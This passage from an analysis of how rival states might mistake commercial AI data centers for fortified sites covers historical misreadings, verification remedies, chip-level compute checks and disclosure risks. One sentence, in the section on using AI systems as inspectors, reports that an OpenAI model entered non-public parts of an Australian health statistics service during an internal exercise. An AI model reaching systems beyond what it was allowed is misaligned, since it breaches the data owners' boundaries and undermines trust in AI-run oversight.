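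Officials briefing reporters that day gave the al-Shifa factory's security as a further reason for suspicion. They said the site had a secured perimeter and Sudanese soldiers on patrol, and that they knew of no commercial products made there. But the factory made medicines for people and animals, and had a contract to supply Iraq under a United Nations program. Engineers and foreign visitors who knew the factory described it as open and lightly guarded. A fence would have been unremarkable in any case, because pharmaceutical factories need to protect their stock from theft.

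American officials had little opportunity to learn what the al-Shifa factory sold. The United States had withdrawn its embassy staff from Khartoum in 1996, and a small group planned the strike in secret. Anyone who could have told them was probably outside that group. The United States also did not know that the factory had changed hands a few months before the strike.

The dispute has never been fully settled. The United States did not publish its laboratory data and opposed Sudan's request for a United Nations investigation. Tests commissioned by the factory's owner found no trace of the chemical, though the owner had an interest in that result. In 1999 the United States released the owner's frozen bank accounts rather than defend the freeze in court. President Clinton and his senior advisers later told the 9/11 Commission that they still thought the strike was right. The commission noted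 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

On this evidence, the Americans were probably wrong about the factory, and the claim about its security looks especially weak. The strike reportedly killed a night watchman, and it deprived a poor country of an important source of medicine. Estimates of how many people died as a result are largely guesswork. The commission also thought that the controversy, along with other criticism of that day's strikes, probably affected later decisions about using force against bin Laden. Misreading a site can therefore make a government slower to respond to a real threat later.

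### AT&T's nuclear-proof telephone network

A commercially owned facility can also serve a military purpose. In the 1960s AT&T, which ran most of America's long-distance telephone service, built a coast-to-coast cable to withstand nuclear war. The route avoided major cities, which were likely targets. Its underground stations had blast doors, generators, and enough food and fuel for the staff to stay inside for weeks. The cable carried both ordinary and military calls, and some stations housed switches for the Pentagon's own telephone system.

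Every feature of the stations had a possible business explanation. A telephone company needs backup power, land is cheaper away from cities, and a buried cable is safe from storms. An analyst who accepted these explanations one by one would have wrongly concluded that the stations were ordinary. The blast doors and the weeks of food were the best clues, because few telephone customers would have paid for them.

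Soviet analysts could have missed the hardening of AT&T's cable stations, but there is no public evidence that they did. AT&T was fairly open about the cable, and the Soviets had good reason to expect the Pentagon to protect its communications.

In *The Faces of Verification* (1977), Perry, a researcher at RAND, warned that analysts may overlook some events "merely because they seem unremarkable", and that a state could pass off concealment as harmless building work. In a longer secret report, *Breakout Warning* (1977), Perry said that American satellites could by then show which cars had license plates, though not quite the numbers on them. Even with that detail, interpreters could no longer be sure that some of the objects in their photographs were strategic weapons.

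### What corrected the mistakes

The table compares the cases in which an observer raised an alarm. "Ordinary practice" means what the observer knew about normal behavior at that kind of place.

| Case | Private channel | Access | Knowledge of ordinary practice | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman shelters | Yes | No | Of limited use, since the practice had changed | Owner removed the shelters |
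| Soviet control silos | Yes | No | Improved with more intelligence | Observer accepted the explanation |
| Pipeline fires | Not needed | No | Good enough | Analysts dropped the suspicion |
| RYaN | Not used | Yes, to public places | Poor in Moscow | Never clearly resolved |
| Kumchang-ri | Set up for the purpose | Yes | Of limited use | Inspectors ruled out a reactor |
| Al-Shifa | Not used | No | Poor | Missile strike |

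Access was decisive only at Kumchang-ri. The silo disputes ended without it, and KGB officers could walk past British ministries every day, but this helped them little. A visit helps most when the observer has a specific question that inspecting the site can settle, such as whether a tunnel contains a reactor.

Knowledge of ordinary practice was the easiest remedy. It resolved the concern about the pipeline fires without a meeting, and planners who knew more about the al-Shifa factory's business might have spared it. But people with that knowledge have to be able to contradict those who are worried. Gordievsky's colleagues knew what was normal in London but did not think it was their job to say so.

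A standing channel gave the United States and the Soviet Union time to resolve the silo disputes. The United States took about four years to accept the Soviet explanation of the control silos, and neither side took drastic action in the meantime. The decision to strike al-Shifa took only 13 days. The channel probably mattered less than this comparison suggests, since governments that are willing to keep talking are less likely to attack each other anyway. The Soviet Union, unlike Sudan, could also have retaliated with thousands of nuclear weapons.

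These cases do not show how often governments misread buildings. They are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, and five well-known errors could come from ten judgments or from ten thousand. An analyst judging a data center would need a base rate and a false-alarm rate, and these cases provide neither. Graybeal's list of American complaints is slightly more useful because it was not chosen for error. He counted eight complaints and knew of one clear violation. But the list leaves out sites that analysts examined and never complained about.

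Data centers also differ from these sites in ways that make some of the lessons hard to apply. The SALT I disputes were about written limits, so each side knew what to ask, but no agreement limits how many generators a data center may have. The American government also owned the Minuteman silos and could order the shelters removed. To change a data center, it would have to persuade or compel a company, which might have promised its customers the feature that caused the alarm.

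Kumchang-ri may be the most misleading comparison to a data center. A plutonium reactor needs a chamber of a certain size, so inspectors who find only narrow tunnels can rule one out, and a government would need a long time to make room for one. Inspectors at a data center could check for a reinforced roof or a bunker in much the same way, but they could not see whether the owner kept copies of its checkpoints at a distant site. The owner could also start doing so the day after they left.

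## Ways to show that a data center is commercial

A data-center company usually cannot remove the generators that alarm a rival, because its customers need them. Preventing a false alarm therefore requires giving the rival better information about the site.

### Published norms

The easiest remedy is to publish data on how ordinary data centers are protected. An industry body could survey operators every year and report, for each region and type of site, how many have their own power plant, how much of the load their backup generators can carry and how many have reinforced roofs. Foreign analysts could then see how often ordinary sites have a given feature, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. No government would have to agree to the survey. The Uptime Institute already asks operators about redundancy and could add a few questions about roofs and bunkers.

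A worldwide average would be misleading, since a reinforced roof means much less in Abu Dhabi than in Ohio. But dividing the survey by region makes each group small. If a survey finds a feature at none of n sites, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So if none of 77 sites had a reinforced roof, the true share could still be almost 4%. Showing that the share is below 1% would take about 300 sites, and few regions have that many large AI data centers.

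A rival might distrust an American organization's survey of American companies. But the rival could check part of the results by comparing the reported share of sites with private power plants against permits and its own satellite images.

Norms also go out of date quickly, but publishing them every year limits the problem. In the earlier example of 400 sites, the analyst relied on an old figure for ordinary practice. Using even last year's survey would probably have removed most of the error.

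### Differences that a satellite can see

SALT II limited heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union also had tankers and naval patrol planes that closely resembled its bombers. The negotiators agreed not to count a plane as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 of its tankers such differences. The differences had to affect what the plane could do, so a painted stripe would not have been enough.

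A visible label was acceptable for some aircraft. When the US Air Force equipped B-52G bombers with cruise missiles, it added curved fairings where the wings met the body so that Soviet satellites could identify the converted planes. The fairings did not affect the planes' ability to carry missiles. A label like this is useful only if both sides have promised to apply it and can detect a converted plane that lacks it.

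The equivalent for a data center would be a visible feature that leaves the site unable to keep computing through an attack. The table suggests some candidates.

| Feature | What the site could not do | Time needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Generators for only part of the load, and no private power plant | Run all its chips after losing the grid | Weeks, if trailer-mounted turbines are available |
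| Cooling units in the open | Keep computing after a strike on the cooling | Probably years at a large site |
| Light roof, photographed during construction | Withstand drones or missiles | Months, with visible work |

Exposed cooling equipment is the best of these, because a building full of AI chips cannot run for long without cooling, however thick its roof is. Most large AI sites already have this equipment outside, so their owners would only have to leave it in view. This would not help with sites such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside.

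Limited backup power is easier to reverse, but it is still evidence that a site is commercial. On the earlier figures, an ordinary site is four times as likely as a hardened one to lack full backup. If this evidence is independent of the rest, it reduces a flagged site's chance of being hardened from 8% to about 2%, which is below the 5% threshold for covert sabotage in the earlier example.

The drawback of leaving a data center unhardened to reassure China is that it remains vulnerable to all attackers, including those with no interest in AI. That adds little risk in Georgia. In the Gulf, the owner would have to leave a roof weak even though Iran has threatened to attack it, and would probably not consider reassuring China worth that risk.

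### Advance notice and a place to ask

An owner may have a good reason to build something unusual, such as a tunnel for bank records. Its government could tell the rival government the location, size, purpose and expected dates before digging starts. The rival could also ask about anything it noticed itself. These exchanges would help explain why the owner wanted the feature, which satellite images leave uncertain. The two governments would have to agree to the arrangement, though not necessarily by treaty, and the owner would have to tell its own government what it was doing.

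A government can give a false explanation, but a detailed one is easier to disprove than a simple denial because the rival can compare it with permits, equipment orders and later photographs. Suppose the owners of 90% of ordinary sites could give an account that survives such checks, but only 30% of hardened sites could. Giving such an account would lower a flagged site's chance of being hardened from 8% to about 3%, and failing to give one would raise it to 39%. A channel for questions could therefore increase suspicion of an ordinary company that refuses to answer.

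When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, which might eventually carry such questions. They also agreed to continue their dialogue on AI. They had held the first round earlier that month under the arrangement they use for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the agreement, which are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

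The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that in mid-November public statements still did not cover who would staff the incident channel, which incidents a government should report or what would happen after an alert. It cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

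Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two leaders agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. They are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

None of these announcements mentions buildings. Bessent described the channel as a way for a government to report serious incidents with its own models. An analyst worried about a tunnel wants to ask about the other side's construction, and a tunnel is not an incident. The Standing Consultative Commission's rules let each side raise situations it found ambiguous, and adding a similar sentence to the new arrangement would be an easy improvement.

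Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?* that people often propose the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model for such a channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up these centers in 1987, and the American and Russian centers operate around the clock. Much of their work is passing on notices that agreements require, such as warnings of missile launches. They are therefore a good model for announcing a tunnel in advance, but less obviously suited to arguments about what is inside it.

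The connection to trade talks could help, because trade officials are more likely than military duty officers to understand power contracts and land deals, which explain most of the puzzling features. But trade officials may find it harder to get permission to discuss secret satellite images.

### Visits and checks on the chips

Data-center owners already let in insurers, customers' auditors and companies that certify the equipment. They could also invite neutral engineers to confirm that a site has no bunker, that its roof meets only the local building code and that its tanks hold two days of fuel. These features are hard to assess from satellite images. The owner could arrange the visit alone, but a rival state would trust the findings more if it had helped choose the engineers. If the rival wanted to send its own inspectors, it would need the host government's consent and probably the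 tenants' too.

Owners may fear that inspectors will steal secrets or plan a later attack. Limiting the visit to the roof, basement and power equipment would keep inspectors away from the computers and avoid most of the risk of theft. It would not help much against a later attack, because inspectors would still see the fuel tanks and cooling pipes, which a saboteur would want to see.

Checking what the chips are doing could make it less important whether a building is hardened, though it does not settle that question. A rival that knew a site was used only to answer customers' questions would lose little if it missed hardening such as a thick roof, so it could wait for much stronger evidence before acting.

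In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check for large training runs:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model.
3. Inspectors collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and check that the declared training would have produced them.
4. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can assemble a large undeclared stock.

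The sample does not have to be large. If a secret run uses a share f of the chips and inspectors check s of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^s.

If a run uses 1% of a site's chips, checking 300 chips gives inspectors about a 95% chance of detecting it, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. If the run uses 0.1% of the chips, the chance is only 26%. The calculation assumes that the snapshots are not falsified and that the chips save them while the run is in progress. It does not cover chips at sites the inspectors do not know about.

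Making the snapshots trustworthy is much harder than choosing the sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, including whistleblowers. The report concluded that states could eventually use these approaches, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. A government that wanted to quickly settle a suspicion about a data center would have to rely mainly on people and documents.

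Human inspectors cannot forget the secrets they see, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. The AI would examine code and commands at the site and might report only whether the facility was creating a destabilizing new model. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If an AI inspector did something similar inside a rival's data center, it could cause the kind of crisis that inspections are meant to prevent.

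### An understanding not to fortify

The MAIM paper proposes formal understandings that states will not fortify their large AI data centers. These would make fortification easier to interpret, since a government that built a bunker after promising not to would be hard to excuse. The main AI powers would all have to agree and would need some way to check compliance.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw partly on the precedent of the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. Such flights would add little today, because commercial satellites can now match the resolution of about 30 centimeters to which the treaty limited cameras. They might be more useful for giving both governments the same pictures and an agreed occasion to discuss them. The precedent is also discouraging, since the United States left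 the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but MIRI considers this argument circular. MIRI argues that avoiding the circularity would mean threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which states would have reason to resist as blackmail. It adds that any transparency obtained this way would need very careful scrutiny.

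MIRI would prefer earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on advanced chip production or on how much computing power states concentrate in data centers. Under such limits, a rival could count chips without having to judge whether a data center's roof was built to withstand an attack. These limits would also restrict AI development far more than a ban on bunkers would.

An understanding not to fortify also needs a definition of fortification. If the definition covered spare power, guards and distant backups, almost every large data center would violate the understanding. A workable definition would probably cover only new underground halls for very large AI sites, interceptors and perhaps heavy roofs. The UAE would find even this unacceptable unless it allowed protection against Iran. The parties could permit such exceptions if the owner gave notice and explained them,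 but a state hardening a site against a superpower could then claim that the hardening was meant for a different attacker.

A treaty looks unlikely for now. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen meeting. But the agreement on human involvement in military decisions suggests that he and Xi can still make short political commitments to each other. They could make a similar commitment that neither country would bury its largest AI data centers. Some American strategists would oppose it, since Mazarr advises hardening them.

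### Emblems for protected systems

The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a different kind of label, a digital emblem for medical and humanitarian computer systems. A red cross on a hospital roof shows armed forces that international law protects the building, but hackers breaking into the hospital's computers cannot see it. The committee's 2022 report described the benefits and risks of a digital emblem, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, later took up work on digital emblems.

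One design is ADEM, which Felix Linker and David Basin published in 2023. A protected organization attaches a digitally signed statement, called an emblem, to its systems, and recognized authorities, such as governments, vouch for the organization. An attacker's software can verify the signature, so an ordinary company cannot simply copy the emblem. The check also looks like normal internet traffic, so a military hacker can avoid a hospital without revealing the attack.

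The digital emblem would remove doubt about whether a particular system has legal protection, but it would not show whether the building around it is hardened. The emblem is for medical services and certain humanitarian work, so most commercial data centers would not qualify, even if they host civilian services such as banking or chatbots.

In a mixed-use data center, the emblem could cover a hospital's servers but not the bank's or the army's servers next to them. This would be useful against hackers, who can often attack one customer and leave another alone. A missile strike, or a hack that shuts down the building's cooling, cannot be limited to one customer in this way. Those attackers might still see from the emblem that patients depend on the site, and the laws of war require them to weigh the harm to patients against the military advantage.

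Governments could create a new sign for civilian data centers. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already uses three orange circles to mark dams, dikes and nuclear power stations. But a new sign would need a treaty, and the United States has never ratified that protocol. The US Army's planned data centers, which are partly military, would presumably not qualify, and marking them would make rivals doubt the sign on other data centers.

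A digital emblem could lead criminals to hospitals, which are frequent victims of ransomware. Hospitals are already easy to find, so the extra danger to them may be small. It would be larger for an aid organization that keeps its servers somewhere discreet. Like the painted emblem, the digital one helps only against attackers who want to obey the law.

### The danger of a target list

Showing that a site lacks protection also shows how to attack it. A promise that a data center has no spare transformer would reassure a nervous rival, but it would be just as useful to a terrorist. The attacks on Amazon and Yandex give owners good reason to take this risk seriously.

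A site like Fairwater Atlanta is worth $24.1 billion, and an idle hour there costs about $550,000. If disclosure raised the yearly risk of total destruction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost would be about $24 million a year. Two weeks of sabotage would cost about $185 million, so disclosure would have to reduce the yearly risk of such sabotage by 13 percentage points to break even, which seems far too much to expect. If disclosure raised the risk of destruction by only 0.001 points, which is more plausible in Georgia, a reduction of 0.13 points would be enough.

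The calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else if a false alarm starts a conflict. That harm could justify disclosure when the owner's interest does not, and might justify a government paying for it.

Some information is much safer to release than the rest. Regional norms don't identify any site, and a photograph of a roof under construction adds little to what a satellite can see. A floor plan showing the controls that all the generators share would greatly help a saboteur. Governments can exchange sensitive details privately to keep them from terrorists, but the rival government still learns them. Barnett and Scher's narrow range applies here too, since the rival has to learn enough to feel able to intervene without anyone else learning it.

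### How far imitation can go

A state that wants to harden a site discreetly could read the published norms and buy everything they list. It could also encourage ordinary companies to buy more protection, perhaps by requiring it in government contracts, so that its own sites stood out less.

A site that copies commercial practice completely gets only commercial protection. It can survive a grid failure and recover its checkpoints, and it may keep out many hackers, but missiles that would destroy a commercial site would destroy it too. Better protection requires unusual construction, which norms make easier to notice. Imitation is therefore a serious problem for detecting cheap measures, but much less of one for detecting bunkers.

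None of the remedies in this section would reliably detect a copy of a checkpoint stored at a distant site. An observer could instead assume that every competent developer keeps one. The observer would then expect sabotage to be less decisive, but would have no reason to treat any one developer's backups as secret preparation for conflict.

Reassurance is also less valuable when hardened sites can successfully imitate ordinary ones. Suppose a neutral visit clears 95% of ordinary sites and 50% of hardened ones, because the other half fail to hide their protection well. A clean report would lower a flagged site's chance of being hardened from 8% to about 5%, which is the example's threshold for covert sabotage. If only 5% of hardened sites could fool the visitors, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

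### Owners who refuse or do not know

A data-center owner knows what the roof is made of and why it bought the generators, but it often knows much less about its tenants' work, and some sites have no tenant yet. A company that only rents out space could not honestly promise that nobody was training a dangerous model inside. Inspectors should ask the tenant about the computing, though the tenant may be harder to identify than the owner.

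Owners may also refuse because of confidentiality agreements or because they see nothing to gain. The Chinese government can probably compel answers more easily than the American government. American authorities could still ask for explanations of unusual features in exchange for permits, tax breaks or leases on Army land. If every applicant had to answer the same few questions, a refusal would not look like a confession.

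The table separates what an operator can do without anybody else's consent from what depends on governments.

| Remedy | Operator alone | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Published norms | Answer an industry survey | No agreement needed |
| Visible differences | Leave cooling and light roofs in view | A treaty, if the differences are to count as proof |
| Notice and questions | Publish reasons for unusual features | An arrangement between rivals, which can be informal |
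| Site visits | Invite neutral engineers | Consent for a rival's inspectors |
| Checks on chips | Keep training records | An agreement, plus equipment both sides trust |
| No fortification | Choose not to build it | A formal understanding and a way to check it |
| Digital emblem | Keep protected customers' systems separate | State authorization and an accepted legal basis |

An operator's explanation is most convincing if it comes before anyone has asked for it. In an announcement about cost and construction speed, Microsoft said that its Atlanta chips had no backup generators. It had no apparent reason to be thinking about Chinese analysts at the time, which makes the statement much more persuasive than it would have been in reply to an accusation.
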